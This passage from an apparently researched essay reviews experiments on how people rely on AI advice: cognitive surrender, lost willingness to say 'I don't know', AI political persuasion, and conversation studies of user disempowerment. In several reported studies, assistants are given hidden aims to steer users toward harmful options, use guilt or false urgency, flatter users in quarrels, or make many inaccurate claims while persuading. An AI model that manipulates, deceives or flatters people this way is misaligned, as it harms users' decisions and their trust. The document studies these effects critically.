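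The weight measures how far the advice moved her, but not whether she should have moved. If the flat costs £1,500, a weight of 1/3 leaves her £200 short. If it costs £1,200, the same weight limits her error to £100. An average weight also doesn't show whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who moves halfway on every question has an average of 0.5, and so does someone who fully adopts the good half of the advice and ignores the bad half.

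For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers can instead count how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's. With either measure, reliance is appropriate only if people take the advice when it helps and keep their own answer when it doesn't. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

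In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some work to find. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

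Some participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. They could consult or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Both came with a short explanation.

In one experiment at a university laboratory, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time if it was correct and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. These rates exclude the puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot, which may be those where they felt sure of their own answers. Of all the puzzles for which the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, participants consulted it and followed its advice on about 42 percent (0.528 × 0.798).

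The scores are a fairer guide because they include every puzzle and because people were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not. People without it got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0 percent right on puzzles where it was set to be correct and 31.5 percent right on puzzles where it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident on average (77 percent compared with 65 percent), and confidence was not significantly lower among those whose chatbot was set to be wrong more often.

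Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the whole. Across all their experiments combined, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its advice 73.2 percent of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. People overrode it and got the puzzle right 19.7 percent of the time, which counts as offloading, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 percent of the time.

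These labels are stronger than the data can support. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone might decide for herself that the ball costs 10 cents, ask the chatbot, and read that she is right. She would count as having surrendered, although she would have given the same answer without it. Shaw and Nave didn't collect initial answers, so they can't calculate the weight on advice or say how many people changed their minds. The fall in scores from 45.8 to 31.5 percent shows that some did. But on balance the wrong advice reduced correct answers by about 14 in 100, a much smaller effect than the figure of 79.8 percent suggests.

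*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study that recorded how 77 people used a language model to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the model's answers. People who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task. They also accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

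Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure by giving some of another 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of right answers from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Under the time limit, people who chose to consult the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 percent right when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong. For this group, whether the chatbot was right affected accuracy far more than the time limit did.

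The best evidence that people can learn to tell good advice from bad comes from an experiment with 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had been right. When this group consulted the chatbot, they overrode its wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92.2 percent compared with 87.6), so they had not simply become more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong advice. Because they received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

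### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

With enough effort, a participant could check the chatbot's answer to a puzzle. But people also ask chatbots about facts they either know or don't, and when they don't, the sensible response may be to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Such details rarely appear in written text, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong, although some stronger models got many of the questions right.

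Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". In Study 1a, people without AI did this on 36 percent of questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the AI. In Study 1b, a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The other three studies also paid some participants for accuracy, with 10 cents added for a right answer, 10 cents deducted for a wrong one, and no change for "I don't know". In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without participants asking for it.

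| Study | Pay for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the unpaid groups, they were correct on 9.2 percent of the questions, compared with 27.5 percent for people without AI. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as leading people to answer questions they would have left blank. In Study 4, everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, so the result can't be due to which people chose to ask for it. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid people rated theirs at 29.6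 out of 100 on average without AI and 75.9 with it.

People asked the AI less often when Marcoccia and colleagues paid them for accuracy. In Study 3, they asked it about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Pay raised the share of correct answers among people with AI by five to seven percentage points in all three studies, but helped people without AI only in Study 2. In Studies 3 and 4, pay also made people with AI slightly more willing to say "I don't know", though they were still far less willing than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that pay would affect this willingness less when AI was available, but found no sign of that. They conclude that people with AI can still use their own judgment but are less willing to.

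Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above one half. Based on the Study 3 figures, paid participants would lose an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Both groups would have done better on average by writing "I don't know" for every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues find this deference striking because earlier research suggests that people usually underweight advice, moving only about a third of the way towards it. But the comparison is loose, because people in the judge-adviser design start from their own estimate, whereas someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is has no estimate to move from.

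### Whether following the advice was irrational

Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI depends on what a person has reason to expect from it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was usually wrong, its users can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who had found chatbots right about films 80 percent of the time would expect to gain 6 cents on each question by following this one, and delegating would be the right choice under formal models of advice. The experiments do show that people rarely noticed, or rarely acted on, anything in the wrong answers that might have revealed the errors. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

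Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender isn't always irrational, and their own results make it possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot has to be before access to it helps. In the laboratory experiment, if the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, people with access to it score about

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent.

If people used the chatbot in the same way however accurate it was, they would score 45.8 percent, the same as without it, when it was right about 36 percent of the time. A chatbot that was right half the time should therefore have raised their scores slightly, to about 51 percent, and one that was right 95 percent of the time would raise them to about 69 percent. With the chatbot that was right half the time, people would have scored about 58 percent if they had done as well on the puzzles it got wrong as people did without a chatbot. Their failure to tell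 good advice from bad therefore lowered their score by about seven points.

These experiments don't show how often people act on wrong advice in daily life, because the experimenters decided how often the AI was wrong. If Mara follows 80 percent of the wrong advice she receives, she acts on 4 wrong answers out of every 100 answers when 5 are wrong, and on 24 when 30 are wrong. That percentage could rise when errors are rare, since people may stop looking for them. It could also be lower for a decision like Mara's, because people may think harder about leaving a parent than about a puzzle worth 20 cents.

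### Advice on questions with no right answer

According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), most studies of overreliance have used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. Mara's question isn't like that. An adviser could recommend what she wants for reasons she rejects, or recommend the opposite for reasons she shares. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tested which kind people prefer. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

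One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a participant who put family above achievement, the replies went like this:

- The adviser that matched both her decision and her reasons recommended keeping the family time, because being present is how she cares for her children.
- The adviser that matched only her decision also recommended keeping the family time, but because saying no now would leave her free for a bigger offer later.
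- The adviser that matched only her reasons recommended the promotion, because the extra money would help her care for her children in the long run.

Participants said they would want to ask the adviser that matched their reasons but not their first inclination 40 percent of the time, the one that matched both 31 percent of the time, and the one that matched only their inclination 29 percent of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative based on what they care about. If so, people don't always consult an adviser to confirm their first inclination.

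That preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. The adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that matched only their reasons. Participants also rejected all three advisers more often as the AI's role grew, from 12 percent of cases when they would only consult it, to 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The 12 and 38 percent figures are directly comparable because they cover the same six tasks.

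The study measured which adviser people said they would use, and no participant had to live with the consequences. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire. A participant who put family first might still have wanted the promotion, in which case the adviser that seemed to disagree with her was supporting the choice she preferred. The study didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision after reading the advice.

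People also form opinions of advisers by watching one adviser correct another. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser's help. In some versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid choice. The adviser then found the mistake by consulting a rule book or asking an AI to check, or the AI flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

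Participants who saw a mistake trusted the human adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again, but they didn't trust the AI more for catching it. Whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI stepped in automatically made no detectable difference, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Kim and colleagues told participants to follow the guidance and gave them no way to check it, and the AI was always right. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people would override a wrong correction.

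Asking people how much they trust an AI isn't a good substitute for testing whether they override its wrong advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that features of a task can change how much people rely on advice without changing how much they say they trust it. Someone might tell a researcher that she doesn't particularly trust her AI assistant and still follow its wrong advice.

### Remedies

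The simplest remedy is a warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. This is unsurprising because readers can't use a warning that appears under every answer to work out which answers are wrong.

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most of the more ambitious remedies either help people judge how reliable the AI is or get them to consider the evidence themselves. An AI can signal its reliability by expressing uncertainty. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". This helps them tell good advice from bad only if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer equally, people will reject more correct answers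 as well as more wrong ones.

Explanations have a similar weakness. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot explained its wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research that found explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A link to the listings behind a rent figure might do that for Mara, but a paragraph on why her career should come first gives her little to check.

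*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations and more detailed advice in a preregistered experiment. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of all trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8 percent and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. About two-thirds of the overrides were therefore mistaken. The different interfaces changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode wrong advice.

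People who often override AI advice are therefore not necessarily showing good judgment. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance, and cites people who hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when it was much more accurate than humans. They remained reluctant even when given explanations. A remedy that makes people reject both good and bad advice more often will help them only if the adviser is bad.

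One remedy that gets people to consider the evidence themselves is *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts the quick acceptance of advice, for instance by having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. Mara could try this by writing down on Tuesday, before opening the assistant, whether she would take the job and why. She would then have an initial answer, which Shaw and Nave's participants never gave, and could see how far the advice had moved her. But she might become attached to her first answer and, like many judges in the older experiments, give good advice too little weight.

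Other interventions come after the advice. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that people got better at spotting flawed claims when they were asked questions designed to make them reason about a model's answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants rated whether an AI's plan for a piece of work was ready to use, before and after an intervention that focused on assumptions or on "what if" questions. The study counts how many people changed their ratings but assesses overreliance separately. That is sensible, because a person who changes her rating may have been right the first time.

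In Shaw and Nave's experiment, combining pay with feedback made people better at both accepting correct AI advice and overriding wrong advice. This is hard to reproduce outside a laboratory because people often never learn whether an answer was correct. Mara could get feedback on the assistant's rent figures by comparing them with the listings for a few weeks, but she has no similar way to check its advice about her father.

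## Experiments with AI advisers that try to influence people

Nobody had given the chatbots in those experiments an opinion to promote. But the operator of a job-search app that earns a fee for every accepted offer has a reason to push users to accept. To study advisers with aims like this, some researchers have an AI push people towards a particular opinion or choice, then compare them with people who talked to a different adviser or to none.

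### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The model had instructions to persuade them to take a particular side. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no such conversation.

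A March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by about 12 points on average compared with the control group. Someone who moves from 40 to 52 on a 100-point scale has covered a fifth of the distance to full agreement, so her weight on advice, as measured in the judge-adviser experiments, is 0.2. It would be 1 if she fully adopted the AI's position. The same average could result from everyone moving 12 points or from one person in five moving 60 and the rest not moving.

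Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in moral terms, did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

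They also trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the freely available Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The procedure picks replies only by their effect on the listener, so it counts as manipulation on Klenk's account, though many of the replies may have given good reasons.

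An AI fact-checker, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested against professional human fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But the more persuasive methods tended to produce more errors. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to use information, and 78 percent of the time under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points and produce 22 checkable claims per conversation. Six or seven of those claims (30 percent) would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation for the average combination.

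The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

These results are hard to square with the rational listener in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, whose beliefs would not shift on average if she knew that the AI would argue for an assigned side whatever the facts were. Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 issues, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions, and on average people moved towards the assigned side. They either didn't know how one-sided the case was or didn't allow for it enough. (Agreement with a policy also depends on values, which the model leaves out.)

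### AI compared with skilled human persuaders

People have always faced skilled persuaders, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues that everyone argued about, and the best of them could win £1,000.

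| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points gained over control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

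The coaching tool showed debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but their results improved so little that the difference could have been due to chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write less and reply more slowly. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When it was limited to about 55 words per message and had to wait 92 seconds before replying, it did no better than the coached debaters. Over a typical conversation, the unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater about 280. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, this comparison can't show which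 of them mattered. But groups of persuaders that made more claims were also more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones.

The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which would leave about 23 seconds to check each of 37 claims. Participants did not seem to sense inaccuracies either, since those whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. Like Hardwig's layman, they depended on a source they could not easily check, but theirs was arguing for a side chosen in advance.

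The effects had mostly faded when 2,782 of the participants rated the same statements again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after one month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. These follow-ups measured the effects of only one or a few conversations, and nobody knows whether an assistant that someone talks to every day would have a more lasting effect.

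A short-lived effect is enough if the person acts on it straight away. In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, 2,888 people talked to an AI, a canvasser or a control chatbot, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable, but the charity already had the first donation. Mara has to reply by Friday, so an assistant would only need to influence her for three days.

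These experiments don't show whether the AI would be more persuasive than the people Mara knows. The human persuaders were strangers who had to type every word during the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that friends and doctors may do better with people who already trust them. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys. Most people don't spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot without being paid, though someone with a difficult personal decision may well talk to one for longer.

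### Assistants with a hidden aim

Experiments on political opinions don't show whether the AI left people better or worse off, because nobody can mark an opinion as right or wrong. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, avoided this problem by giving every question a best option. They gave 233 people three scenarios each. Some were about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a fixed budget, and others were about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one of which suited the imaginary user, while the others would do some harm. One fitness tracker, for instance, looked cheap but needed a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

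Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns. A neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. A manipulative one had one of the harmful options as a hidden target. Its scoring rule gave it 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third assistant had the same target and scoring rule, plus a list of psychological tactics such as flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

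| Change in preference | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Giving the assistant a hidden aim raised the share of harmful changes by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of scenario. Sabour and colleagues also counted switches from one harmful option to another, so some of the people counted had already made a poor choice. The ratings are more direct evidence that the assistant with a hidden aim put people off good choices. On a ten-point scale, people with the neutral assistant raised their average rating of the best purchase from 6.2 to 7.2, while people whose assistant had a hidden aim lowered theirs from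 6.4 to 5.8.

People also moved towards a harmful option in more than a quarter of the purchases after talking to the neutral assistant, which was trying to help them. Without the neutral group for comparison, a reader might have blamed all of the harmful changes on manipulation.

Few people noticed the hidden aim. Sabour and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in participants' comments, but didn't ask about it directly. In the purchase scenarios, 5 of the 38 people with the manipulative assistant expressed suspicion, as did 11 of the 38 whose assistant also had the list of tactics. Nobody with the neutral assistant did. In the emotional scenarios, suspicion was even less common, and about equally so in all three groups. Most people described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

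The experiment doesn't show how much the assistants' influence depended on secrecy, because none of them openly promoted a particular fitness tracker. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary person with imaginary money, and may have cared less about the budget than they would about their own.

### Whether manipulative tactics work

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger study. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

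Both versions of the model had a covert goal. One also had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. The control group read a set of cards instead. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how much one-sided information itself influences people.

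In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8 percent of the second version's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The results for investments were similar, except that the first version was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards. The instruction to manipulate seemed to matter more only for supplements, where the first version got more people to change sides than the cards did and the second did not.

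Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged another group or made them doubt their surroundings. This doesn't prove that appeals to guilt backfire, because a model may turn to them when it is already failing to persuade someone.

If these results hold more generally, a developer who screens an assistant for guilt trips and false urgency could remove the most obvious manipulation but leave most of the influence in place. The version of Gemini instructed not to deceive still had a covert goal, so it counts as manipulative under the hidden-influence test, yet in the policy conversations more than nine in ten of its replies contained none of the cues on the list. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the measure depends on country and subject. Results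 from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and results on any one of the three subjects did not reliably predict results on the others.

### Suggestions while people write

An adviser can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second. They could accept its suggestions word by word with the tab key or type something else.

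The assistant favoured social media for some of these people and opposed it for others. Jakesch and colleagues did this by placing a hidden instruction before the person's text. When someone argued strongly for the other side, though, the model suggested text that agreed with them. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the person's latest sentence, which kept steering the suggestions back to the assigned view.

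Independent judges found that the posts leaned towards the assistant's opinion. This was partly to be expected, because the assistant had written some of the text, but people's own views had also shifted the same way when they filled in a survey afterwards without the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, and point out that a model could have this effect without anyone having chosen its opinion. They used a strongly slanted assistant to see what was possible, so an ordinary one may have a much weaker effect.

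Letting the assistant do the writing is riskier than it looks if Mara hasn't yet decided, because many people find out what they think by writing it down. If she had used the assistant to draft a list of reasons for and against the move, each phrase it suggested could have influenced her decision a little, and she would have remembered writing the list herself.

Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. A label of this kind identifies the writer but not the writer's aim, which is more useful to know when deciding how much to discount a message.

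### Flattery

A sycophantic assistant pushes each person the way they already lean, rather than pushing everyone toward the same view. To find out how common this is, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models on average told the writer that they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

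In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel of this kind and one of two AI replies, then answered as if the quarrel were theirs. One reply took the user's side and the other agreed with the forum. On a seven-point scale, people who read the flattering reply judged themselves 2.04 points more in the right than people who read the other reply. They were also 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

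In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 1.04 points for being in the right and 0.49 for willingness to make amends. Perhaps people are harder to sway about a quarrel they remember than about one they have just read. The effect may arise partly because the flattering model's replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

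Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one but did not include a group with no adviser. The difference between the two groups could therefore mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. No one can say who was at fault in the 800 private quarrels, so some of the people who became surer may have been right. But the flattering model took the user's side about as often as commercial models do, so it is a fair stand-in for the assistant that someone like Mara would use.

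Participants preferred the flattering model. They rated its replies about 9 percent higher in quality in both experiments, trusted it more, and said they were more willing to use it again, though people who say this may not actually return. A developer who trains a model on users' approval would therefore be rewarding flattery. The preference also weakens Mara's assurance that she would stop following the assistant if it let her down, because if it wrongly told her that she had treated her father well, she would probably think more highly of it.

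### The same technique in a good cause

Persuasion by AI can also do some good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. They followed participants for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that giving people information is a very effective way to persuade them, which fits their own results. But the method can also promote false beliefs, as Costello and other colleagues reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

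Suppose one chatbot argues that the moon landings happened and another argues that a film studio faked them. Both are patient and polite, answer every objection with a dozen specific claims, and don't use guilt or fear. If each shifts its listeners' beliefs by 12 points, a chart of the results would look the same for both, even though most people would call the first conversation advice and the second manipulation.

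The most obvious difference is that the first chatbot's conclusion is correct, but that isn't enough. If it had invented a document to prove its point, it would have used a false belief to give its listener a true one, and on Noggle's account that is still manipulation. It matters more whether the chatbot's supporting claims are true and whether it has left out anything that would change the conclusion. If it meets both conditions, the listener can check any claim and the argument will still hold. The chatbot that argues for a hoax depends on her not checking, or on her checking only what it suggests.

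If the honest chatbot's designers told it which conclusion to reach, it would have argued for that conclusion whatever the evidence was, just like Mara's secretly sponsored adviser. The designers presumably chose their conclusion because the evidence supports it, while the sponsor chose one that makes it money. Someone reading only the transcript couldn't tell the difference without knowing who wrote the instructions and why. If the chatbot stated its aim at the start, the reader would at least know to ask about this.

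On this view, the size of a change in opinion doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate, and neither does its duration, because false beliefs can last as long as true ones. Researchers could get a better indication by ending an experiment with one more step, in which they show participants the AI's instructions and a fact-check of every claim it made, with the important omissions filled in, and then ask for their opinions again. People who had changed their minds for good reasons should mostly keep their new opinions, at least on questions of fact.

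## Observation of real conversations and daily use

In an experiment, researchers decide what the adviser is trying to do and how often it is wrong. To find out how often people hand over their judgment in daily use, researchers have to study conversations that people started for their own reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large-scale attempt to do this, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

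### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. They use "values" to mean principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. The definition leaves out how much power someone has over her circumstances. A millionaire who is badly deceived about his situation may therefore be more disempowered than a prisoner who understands his own and acts on what he cares about.

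One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or she could have the facts and her priorities right but, short of time, send a public comment written by the AI that misstates her position.

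Deference isn't disempowering in itself under this definition. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else take charge. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either. A traveller who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing she needs to see the world accurately or act on her values. Sharma and colleagues are therefore closer to the philosophers who defend deference than to the actuator argument. But they also mention an extreme case that would make people actuators, in which their judgments and actions are no longer their own and they are mere "substrates" through which AI lives.

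A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so researchers usually can't tell whether she acted against them. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure *disempowerment potential*, whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about her own health. The doctor could misuse that control, but most patients are better off having a doctor.

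There are three kinds of potential. *Reality distortion potential* arises when the AI could give the user a false picture of the world, *value judgment distortion potential* when she delegates moral judgments to the AI, and *action distortion potential* when she delegates decisions or actions that involve her values. The researchers define the last two by delegation, although they consider it harmless in itself. Someone who lets an AI make many decisions and is well served by it could therefore get the same rating as someone it misleads.

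### How the researchers rated the conversations

The conversations were a random sample from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user meant harm. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7 percent of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. If a rating was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret.

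Finally, models summarised the behaviour in the rated conversations, sorted similar summaries into clusters and described each cluster. This let the researchers study patterns without reading private conversations. The quotations in these descriptions illustrate what users wrote, but aren't their exact words.

For actions, the rating is mild if a person asks whether to send a message now but still decides for herself. It is moderate if she hands over some significant decisions, and severe if she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. Mara's conversation would probably be rated moderate, since she asked whether to take the job, accepted the answer and had the assistant write the letter.

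Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the research:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Action distortion has the highest moderate rate and the lowest severe rate, so people fairly commonly hand over a few important decisions but very rarely hand over most of them.

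The averages are low partly because many people use Claude for programming. Software development made up about 40 percent of conversations, and less than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential. The rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5 percent in Anthropic's summary) and roughly 5 percent in those about health or society. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users could have a much higher average even if it behaved the same way.

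### What people handed over

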